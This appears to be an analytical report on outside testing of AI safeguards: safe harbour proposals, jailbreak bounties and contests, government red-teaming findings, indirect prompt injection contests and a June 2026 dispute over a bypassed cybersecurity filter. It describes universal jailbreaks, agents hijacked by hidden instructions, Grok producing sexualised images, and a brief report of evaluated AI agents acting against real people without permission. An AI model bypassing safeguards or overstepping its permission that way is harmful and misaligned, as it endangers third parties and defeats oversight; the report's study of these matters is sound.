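Researchers discovered after GPT-4's release that its safeguards were weaker in languages with little training data. A provider whose testers work mainly in English could easily miss a problem like this. One of the researchers, Zheng-Xin Yong, later co-wrote the safe harbour proposal.

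In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published *Fake Friend*, a test of ChatGPT's advice to teenagers. Its researchers posed as three 13-year-olds with problems involving self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They also sent 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's API and classed 53% of the 1,200 answers as harmful.

The group chose prompts on dangerous subjects, and the API lacks some of the app's protections, so the result doesn't mean that half of teenagers' conversations with ChatGPT go wrong. The conversations in the app are better evidence of what a teenager might see, although there were far fewer of them.

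OpenAI responded that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and handles sensitive situations. In September it announced parental controls and a system for estimating users' ages. By then the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued the company, so it is impossible to tell how much the test contributed to these changes.

Invited testers could have found the same failures, since typing a teenager's questions takes no special skill. OpenAI does consult outside experts on such subjects. Davidson and colleagues note that it reported having a network of about 300 physicians and reducing undesired responses by 39–52%, but they object that it published too little about how it measured the improvement and whether anyone independent had checked it. Uninvited testers are useful here even if they find nothing new, because parents have little reason to rely on a company's assessment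 of its own product.

The failures of xAI's chatbot Grok were much more visible. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Davidson and colleagues, citing press reports, put the number of such images at 20,000 or more by early January. They believe the alarm came from users rather than from the company's own checks.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate later estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images. The estimate for children corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could change it by about 20% in either direction.

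The group could count Grok's images without prompting it, because Grok had posted them publicly on X. Most chatbot conversations are private, so outsiders usually have to test a chatbot to find out how it fails. Counting public images also carried legal risk. X had sued the same group in 2023 over earlier research, although a judge dismissed the case the following year.

In mid-January 2026, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Nine Reuters reporters tested the new limits by uploading clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asking for sexualised versions, often telling Grok that the person hadn't consented. Everyone pictured had in fact agreed to take part, so the test didn't create such images of strangers.

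Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round late that month. The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received the reply "Legacy Media Lies".

Plain requests were enough to expose this failure, so an invited tester would have found it within minutes. The case is therefore weak evidence that outsiders find flaws insiders can't, but much better evidence that someone outside the company should be free to check whether an announced repair works. In Midjourney's case, a company worried about copyright claims has an obvious reason not to invite anyone to look for copied films.

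The examples support the premises about harms after release and the need for independence more than the premise about deterrence. A campaign group, a news agency and an artist all ran their tests without a safe harbour. But Reuters has lawyers and doesn't need Grok for most of its work. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on access to a model has more to lose, and if the student abandons a test, nobody learns what it would have shown.

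### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

Longpre and colleagues propose two kinds of protection. A *legal safe harbour* is a promise not to take legal action against a researcher who follows published rules. In the draft wording, the provider also agrees to treat the research as authorised under American hacking law, to waive any terms that would forbid the research, and, if someone else sues, to say publicly that the researcher acted in good faith. The promise can't bind prosecutors, so a researcher who creates illegal material could still face charges.

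A *technical safe harbour* protects the researcher's account. A provider could offer one by letting an independent organisation approve researchers in advance. A university, for example, could vet its own staff and give them access through its API keys. The provider could trace any misuse to the university, which would be responsible for it. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data.

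The alternative is a fair appeal. Researchers would register a study beforehand, giving their names, institution, API key, dates and the forbidden subjects they planned to cover. If the provider's system flagged the account, the company would check three things:

- whether the researcher belonged to a recognised institution
- whether the flagged requests matched the plan
- whether the researcher had broken the rules on disclosure

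A company that still had concerns could suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

In return, researchers could test only the systems the policy covers. They would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not disrupt the service, harm other users or deliberately look at other people's data. If they came across such data by accident, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

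These conditions suit a university laboratory better than some of the people who exposed the failures above. Southen, an artist, co-wrote the proposal but is listed on it without an institution. Under the appeal system, Midjourney could have rejected Southen at the first check. The proposal would admit nonprofits with a record of trusted research, which might help a campaign group but not someone working alone.

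The confidentiality rule can also delay news that a safeguard isn't working. If Reuters had kept quiet for 90 days after its second round of tests, the public would not have learned until late April that Grok's new limits weren't working. Exempting failure rates from the rule would avoid this delay.

### Attackers, publication, cost and dangerous subjects

Longpre and colleagues argue that legal protection would depend on what people did, which a court could examine afterwards. Attackers would certainly claim to be researchers to get that protection, but one who stole data or sold a jailbreak would not qualify.

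This reply works less well for account suspensions, because the provider has to act before it knows everything. Suppose an attacker sends 50 requests a day from a registered account. If the provider leaves the account open during a 30-day review, the attacker gets up to 1,500 more attempts. If it suspends the account at once, an honest researcher may lose a month's work. Under the proposal, the company could suspend first. A better compromise might be to block the disputed subject during the review and let the researcher use the model for other work.

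Publishing a jailbreak can also help attackers. The 90-day delay should be long enough for many repairs to a hosted filter. But in its draft severity scale, Anthropic allows for flaws that have no quick repair, such as a jailbreak that exploits a basic ability of the model. Ninety days may be too short for those. A provider could reasonably ask for longer, but it should have to give its reasons to someone independent.

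Reviewing researchers costs money. Longpre and colleagues expect universities and nonprofits to share the work in exchange for wider access. But a university that must answer for every misuse of its keys may approve only the most cautious studies, which would discourage the same research that the companies had discouraged before.

The proposal is least convincing on the most dangerous subjects. Its safe harbour would cover everything that usage policies forbid, including weapons instructions and sexual images of children, where the case for a ban is strongest. The proposal also recommends that governments give clear guidance on testing for illegal content and protect such testing where appropriate.

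A provider could exclude these subjects and still protect most uninvited testing. None of the three tests above required anyone to generate weapons instructions or images of children. The paper says that the counterarguments deserve fuller treatment and that weighing the benefits against the risks requires more evidence.

### Attempts to make protection standard

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre took the case to American policymakers in June 2024 in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They pointed out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security researchers but did not yet do the same for AI safety researchers. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee also urged the Copyright Office to support the exemption for AI research, but the office advised against it that October.

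*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the same researchers, recommended a standard form for reporting flaws, and disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and include a safe harbour. It also called for a shared system to pass reports to every company affected. This would help because one jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Anthropic currently asks researchers, in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), to send a separate report to each company.

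The most concrete result so far is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that HackerOne launched in January 2026 and that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and agrees not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. The text covers "unintended outcomes" as well as security flaws, so it could protect a test of whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice. It excludes copying a system to build a competing product and withholding findings to demand payment.

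The text doesn't mention suspended accounts. A company that exempts research from its terms would find it hard to justify suspending a researcher for breaking them, but it offers the exemption only "on a limited basis". HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance adds that a company shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw protection afterwards. If the company and the researcher disagree, HackerOne tells them to consult common standards but doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute.

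The protection also covers only the adopting company's own systems. If the publisher of the nursing app adopted the text, it could permit someone to test whether the app gives dangerous advice about doses. But the requests would also reach the underlying model's provider, which would have made no such promise and could warn the publisher or close its account over the test.

HackerOne named no adopters at the launch. It mentioned Anthropic among its customers, but a customer can use the platform without adopting the AI safe harbour. In HackerOne's published record of Anthropic's bounty rules from May 2026, the AI safe harbour field is blank. This could mean Anthropic hadn't adopted it, or only that nobody had filled in the field.

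HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research gives some idea of how quickly its new one for AI research might spread. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found the older one in 171 of 590 programmes, or 29%, about four years after its introduction. The count covers only programmes visible to one researcher's account, and pwnkit hasn't published the underlying data. HackerOne now turns the older text on by default for new programmes, but companies have to select the AI version themselves, so its adoption may well be slower.

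Davidson and colleagues propose adding a standard "Research Use" addendum to the terms of service. It would permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, with suitable ethical oversight. They would model it on the licences that let academics use commercial software and datasets. A researcher comparing five chatbots could then read one set of conditions instead of five.

Their addendum would also help people who aren't testing filters. For example, Anthropic restricts the use of its models to infer people's emotions, and several companies forbid passing a chatbot off as a human, even though some psychology experiments require it. But journalists and campaign groups may not have an ethics board to approve their work. Davidson and colleagues worry that a change in terms could halt a funded project halfway through, so the addendum would need to guarantee permission for the length of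 a study.

### What providers promise now

OpenAI has made the broadest promise to uninvited testers, although it may no longer apply. The July 2024 version of its bounty rules offered safe harbour for "model issues research" but no payment for jailbreaks. OpenAI also said that those rules took precedence over its other agreements. If that wording still stands, a tester could argue that it overrides the usage policy's ban on unsolicited safety testing, but would be unwise to rely on this argument without asking OpenAI first.

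OpenAI's newer safety bounty doesn't resolve the conflict. At its announcement in March 2026, the programme excluded jailbreaks, except in private campaigns that researchers apply to join (OpenAI, 2026). The company may consider other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy, but a pattern of bad advice to teenagers may have no single remedy.

Anthropic promises not to sue people who look for security flaws in good faith, but it alone decides who qualifies. Its disclosure policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models." Anthropic still welcomes reports of jailbreaks, and its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats.

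People who join Anthropic's invited programme get permission to test but lose some independence. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, they must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also asks security researchers to wait for its written notice before they publish and sets no deadline for giving it. OpenAI's 2024 rules aimed to authorise publication within 90 days.

Microsoft, Google and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) offer uninvited testers less protection, because the exceptions in their rules cover only particular settings, official programmes or people with written consent.

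The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 contains the strongest protection against retaliation. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models for monitoring after release. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing or publishing, which should rule out suspensions as well as lawsuits. The evaluators must protect personal data, avoid disruption and follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

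OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. But each company selects the evaluators, using criteria it publishes. The code therefore protects only researchers a company has accepted, while those it rejects remain subject to its ordinary terms of service.

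## Authorised testing and what it has found

*Authorised testing* means attacking or measuring a model's safeguards with the provider's agreement. The testers may be contractors, approved applicants, government researchers or anyone who enters a public contest. Both their findings and the problems nobody asks them to look for matter in deciding whether providers also need testers they didn't invite.

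### Who gets to test

A *contracted red team* works for the provider, often before a model's release. The nonprofit FAR.AI does this for many developers. The security company Gray Swan runs private contests for developers, as Kahn reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). Gray Swan vets the participants, who sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without guardrails.

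The *bug bounties* for biology admit only approved applicants. A *public contest* lets anyone attack a chosen system for a limited time. A *disclosure programme* accepts reports at any time, including ones the provider didn't ask for. Governments also have their own testers, chiefly at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), who work in cooperation with the companies.

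| Form, with an example | Who may enter | Models and subjects | Pay | Secrecy agreement | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted red team (Gray Swan's private contests) | Vetted people | Models the provider chooses, some without guardrails | Set by contract | Yes | Limited by the agreement |
| Bug bounty (Anthropic) | Accepted applicants | Anthropic's most advanced public model; biological threats | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
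| Bug bounty (OpenAI) | Accepted applicants | GPT-5.6; biological threats | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Yes | Limited by the agreement |
| Public contest (Anthropic, February 2025) | Anyone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; chemical weapons | $55,000 in total | Anthropic asked entrants to follow its disclosure policy | As that policy allowed |
| Disclosure programme (Anthropic) | Anyone | Fable 5; cybersecurity | None | No | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
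| Government institute (UK AISI) | Its own staff | Models from cooperating companies; mainly biology and cybersecurity | No bounty | Depends on the arrangement with the company | The institute publishes some findings |

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty get free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the filters then in use, so their results apply to the filters ordinary users face. But Anthropic alone decides which findings deserve payment, and without its permission participants may reveal little more than that the programme exists and that they are part of it.

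### Human attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed results. To test a prototype of its classifiers, Sharma and colleagues gave testers ten forbidden questions and offered a bounty of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all ten in detail. Anthropic estimates that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none succeeded. However, the prototype was much stricter than any filter a provider could deploy.

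From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of its safety filters that covered chemical weapons. Participants spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats trying to get through eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did after that. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. This difference matters less for hacking, because an attacker can often check whether code works by running it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and fixed the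 flaws.

Two later bounties produced no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report 1,736 hours of testing on the 2026 system, for prizes of up to $35,000. Testers found one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to discover. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported more than 1,000 hours of testing in a bounty on its cybersecurity safeguards.

The last column of the table below gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate at which universal jailbreaks are found, calculated from each result. It assumes that every hour of testing is equally likely to produce one.

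| Test | Subject | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Rate the result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty on the prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,000 | 0 | One per 1,000 hours |
| Public demonstration | Chemical weapons | 3,700 | 1 | One per 780 hours |
| Bounty on the 2026 system | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 1,736 | 0 | One per 580 hours |
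| Bounty before Fable 5's launch | Cybersecurity | 1,000 | 0 | One per 330 hours |

All four results are compatible with the same rate of discovery, although the public demonstration looks like a failure beside the three bounties. The Fable 5 result rules out the least because its testers spent the least time. Ten people working 40 hours a week would reach 330 hours in less than a week, so the bounty alone couldn't rule out that such a group would find a universal jailbreak in about that time.

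### When nobody finds a universal jailbreak

Hours of testing aren't really interchangeable, because a few people are much better at finding jailbreaks than the rest. Bounty participants testing the rebuilt version of Anthropic's 2025 design found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. That average leaves out everyone who tried and failed, but it is the relevant figure for an attacker as good as those who succeeded.

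Cunningham and colleagues also give direct evidence that a negative result depends on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty on their two-stage cascade found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty then found some with substantial effort and automated tools, so the filter had universal jailbreaks that the bounty participants missed.

The definition of success also excludes people who get only some of the answers. In the 2025 demonstration, 339 people got an answer to the first question, but only four got answers to all eight. The test's designers were right to treat a method that works on everything as more dangerous than a lucky answer. But someone who needs a single piece of information doesn't need all eight answers, and a provider that reports only universal jailbreaks doesn't tell the public how often that person would succeed.

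A successful jailbreak doesn't always give the attacker the model's full abilities. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 and measured how well it then answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. The researchers didn't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that reduces accuracy less.

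Before Fable 5's launch, an external partner of Anthropic's found that the model complied with none of the partner's single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with or without any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. This shows that copying a known jailbreak wouldn't have worked on those requests, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the model resists people who keep adjusting their approach. UK AISI's testers made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first attempt, even though participants in the bounty had found none.

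Anthropic has also run bounties on filters before deploying them, as it announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. This is probably the most useful time for a bounty, because the company can fix what testers find before attackers can exploit it.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions with a single prompt. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. OpenAI made a similar offer for GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five, which made the prize easier to win. The bounty covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, a version of OpenAI's coding tool, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*, so a jailbreak that worked only in the ChatGPT app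 would not have qualified.

OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme that July and doubled the prize to $50,000. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes. It may have raised the reward because nobody had claimed it, which would suggest that the filters are strong, or because a winner had shown that the search was worth paying for, which would suggest that they are weak. Participants can't reveal which explanation is right because their non-disclosure agreements cover all findings.

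OpenAI also reports that its automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. It says that the search continues after release, and that it reproduces the jailbreaks people report, fixes them and tests the fixes.

### Gray Swan's contest for hijacking agents

The largest recent contest was about a different kind of attack, *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will come across, such as a web page, to take control of the agent. In October 2026, Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The user is the victim of these attacks, so the contest doesn't mainly test filters that stop users from asking for weapons.

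OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's earlier contests to test GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A fixed set of old attacks can show whether a known weakness has come back, but not how Astra would hold up if the same people designed new attacks against it.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in 2024, clever testers could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. He says that models have become much more robust since then, and that fewer people are both able and willing to attack them. The best performer in the original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne, but setting up an attack on an agent now takes more technical skill. A contest with few successful jailbreaks could therefore mean that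 the safeguards are strong or that many of the people who used to break them have stopped trying. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, which should help bring in more capable testers.

### What the government institutes found

UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. But the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that after two years of testing, the institute's researchers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, and that protection still varied between companies.

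Protection can vary just as much within one model. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team needed about five hours to break a model's safeguards on biology but about ten minutes for other harms. The 40-fold improvement may therefore apply only to the subjects that companies have worked hardest to protect.

In 2026, the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Penligent, a security company, reports in its summary of OpenAI's safety document that the institute also found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These seemed to leave the model's abilities intact, unlike the attacks on Claude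 Opus 4. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about, but the institute expected further testing to find more.

This suggests that, in cybersecurity at least, testers are removing only a few of a very large number of weaknesses. Repairs are still worth making because they force attackers to start again. But if skilled people can find a new universal jailbreak in every round, further rounds may be useful mainly for helping the company and the government judge how much they can rely on the filter.

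The institute's times don't directly predict how long a criminal would need. UK AISI had in-depth access to OpenAI's systems, specially configured versions to attack and roughly weekly meetings with the company, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). This helped its testers find failures that outside attackers would have had more trouble reproducing. OpenAI describes the work as a continuing collaboration that isn't tied to one launch, so the testers could also return to test repairs.

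CAISI's best-documented result comes from its work on the security of OpenAI's agents. BrainAI Pro reports that an attack from this work succeeded about half the time, and that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of their being reported. The work combined ordinary software weaknesses with weaknesses in the AI. This quick fix doesn't show that a company can retrain a safety classifier in a day.

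Both institutes depend on companies for this kind of access. UK AISI added a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that includes testing safeguards. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised selected government partners more early access to its most capable new models, as Quartz (2026) reported.

Authorised testing can still cause harm. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cybersecurity evaluation had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The evaluation measured the agents' capabilities rather than the effectiveness of filters, but the incident weakens any assumption that official testers are always safer than uninvited ones.

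### Reporting a jailbreak without an invitation

Anthropic's HackerOne programme for Fable 5 lets people who discover serious cybersecurity jailbreaks report them to the company without revealing them to attackers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), an article in the newsletter AI Frontiers, describes the programme as unusually open. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, but anyone can submit one without a secrecy agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies whose models have the same flaw.

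Its biology bounty does almost the reverse, paying up to $35,000 but forbidding publication without consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, because the government's intervention over Fable 5 gave Anthropic a reason to show that it handled cybersecurity jailbreaks well. Testers therefore have to choose between money and the freedom to publish. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, some researchers may sell jailbreaks on the black market.

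The two writers report that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have and accept only ordinary security flaws, such as a way into other users' accounts. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that the model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply.

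Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so both would benefit from better reporting channels, but they have first-hand experience of the existing ones. They overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to safely report a jailbreak involving biological weapons, because Anthropic has a public form for such reports. The form doesn't solve the problem for other companies' models, or for chemical and nuclear weapons.

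Google says it leaves jailbreaks out because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, which makes a disclosure programme the wrong tool. It prefers the reporting buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a company can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic repaired the June bypass within three weeks, which supports their argument, though some flaws will take much longer. Even a flaw that can't be fixed quickly is worth knowing about, because the company can watch for people using it. Google's buttons are a poor substitute for a disclosure programme because they let a user flag a bad answer but not explain the method that produced it.

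Running an open programme also takes money and attention. Cunningham and colleagues found that submissions improved when they gave testers sample questions and the grading criteria. They stopped giving testers general credits for Anthropic's models, partly to prevent misuse, and did not count people who seemed to be using the free access for something other than testing. A company that accepted reports from everyone would have more weak submissions and misuse to deal with. The extra work is a good reason to publish clear criteria and reject weak reports quickly, but not to refuse reports altogether.

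Fear of lawsuits may also play a part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of known risks could later help someone prove negligence. They also note that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away from it. This shows that OpenAI worried about liability, but it doesn't show that any company ignored a jailbreak report for that reason.

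Providers have a better argument for keeping a jailbreak secret until they have repaired it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to agreements that continue to apply after the repair. Providers could reply that a repaired jailbreak may still work on another company's model or help someone find a variant. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise that deals with most of that risk. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They could also tell governments and other affected companies immediately, which the current agreements don't clearly allow.

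In the longer term, the two writers want an independent body to receive reports, grade them and pass them to every affected company. The CERT Coordination Center has done something similar for ordinary software since 1988, helping companies fix shared flaws and then publishing advisories. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into the same process, but it works only if the AI companies choose to respond.

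### What invited testers don't look for

Invited testers concentrate on finding universal jailbreaks in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, mostly in the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and they have found a great many. More uninvited attackers would probably teach these companies little new about the subjects UK AISI already tests, because its staff can break the safeguards within hours and report the details privately.

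Even in these subjects, a search for universal jailbreaks can miss narrower ones. Within days of Fable 5's launch, Amazon's researchers found a way to make it search for software vulnerabilities, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #76*. The bounty participants, the contractors and the government's testers had all examined the model by then and had not found a universal jailbreak. This example does not show whether the bypass was serious.

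The gaps are much larger elsewhere. None of the bounties described here pays people to count the harmless biology questions that a filter blocks, see what a chatbot tells a 13-year-old about dieting, or check whether an announced repair to an image generator works. Companies that exclude jailbreaks from their programmes also give outsiders little evidence about their safeguards. In the summer of 2026, a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, a grade that indicates little external input. Meta got a D+ and the maker of Grok got a D−.

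Invited testing shows that experts can still get past the best-defended filters, but it reveals too little about how filters handle other users' requests.

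## The Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer and didn't restore Fable until July 1. Much of the public record comes from Anthropic, and most of the government's case comes from unnamed officials.

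### From release to shutdown

Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it insisted on barring the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The two sides also quarrelled over access to the Mythos models, as Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026). The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

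Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. The company had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to it quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Within two days, Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

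Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies, were a concern. According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

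Accounts of what happened on June 12 conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and customers had lost access by about 10 p.m.

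The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, because American rules treat giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export". It also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

The government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model before, and its legal authority to do so was uncertain. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence. It is unsettled whether a provider exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

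### The government's reasons

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, publicly gave the administration's account the next day. He said that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. By his account, the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was clearly serious.

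Other officials were harsher. One accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The article also reported a claim that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Another official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call.

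The government published no evidence for the claim that the bypass opened Mythos's full abilities, and its letter to Anthropic gave no specifics. If the claim was true, the government had a good reason to act within hours, because anyone who learned the technique could have used it on a public model.

The bypass also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use and which already had fewer safeguards. A second reported motive explains that better. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

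Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, gave the main on-the-record account before a House committee in July. He said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, as the body that makes such assessments. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said the rules didn't require them to.

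The order came only a day after Jassy called Bessent, which left little time to evaluate the bypass. Kessler's answer is easier to believe if the evaluation mostly concerned Mythos-class models in general and had begun earlier, as the reports about the NSA suggest. In that case, Amazon's finding may have sped up a decision that some officials already wanted.

### Could weaker models do the same?

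Anthropic argued on June 12 that the demonstration involved a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. In its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

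These tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique could have produced, because tasks that weaker models can also do don't show what the strongest model can do. To learn whether the technique gave access to Mythos's rarer abilities, someone would have to use it to look for flaws that weaker models can't find. Anthropic said the technique exposed no such abilities but described no test of this kind.

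Anthropic also played down the failure of its filter. Its June 12 statement mentioned only the vulnerabilities, and it did not mention the exploit code until June 30. The company called the episode a borderline case involving routine defensive work. In July, however, it published categories that included writing exploits among the high-risk activities Fable's filter should block. By that standard, the filter had failed at least once, even if the result was harmless.

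The best outside opinion came from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty. She read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. In her view, the researchers had obtained help that defenders need from every AI model. Her review wasn't fully independent, because Anthropic chose to share the report with her, but few other outsiders who commented publicly had seen it.

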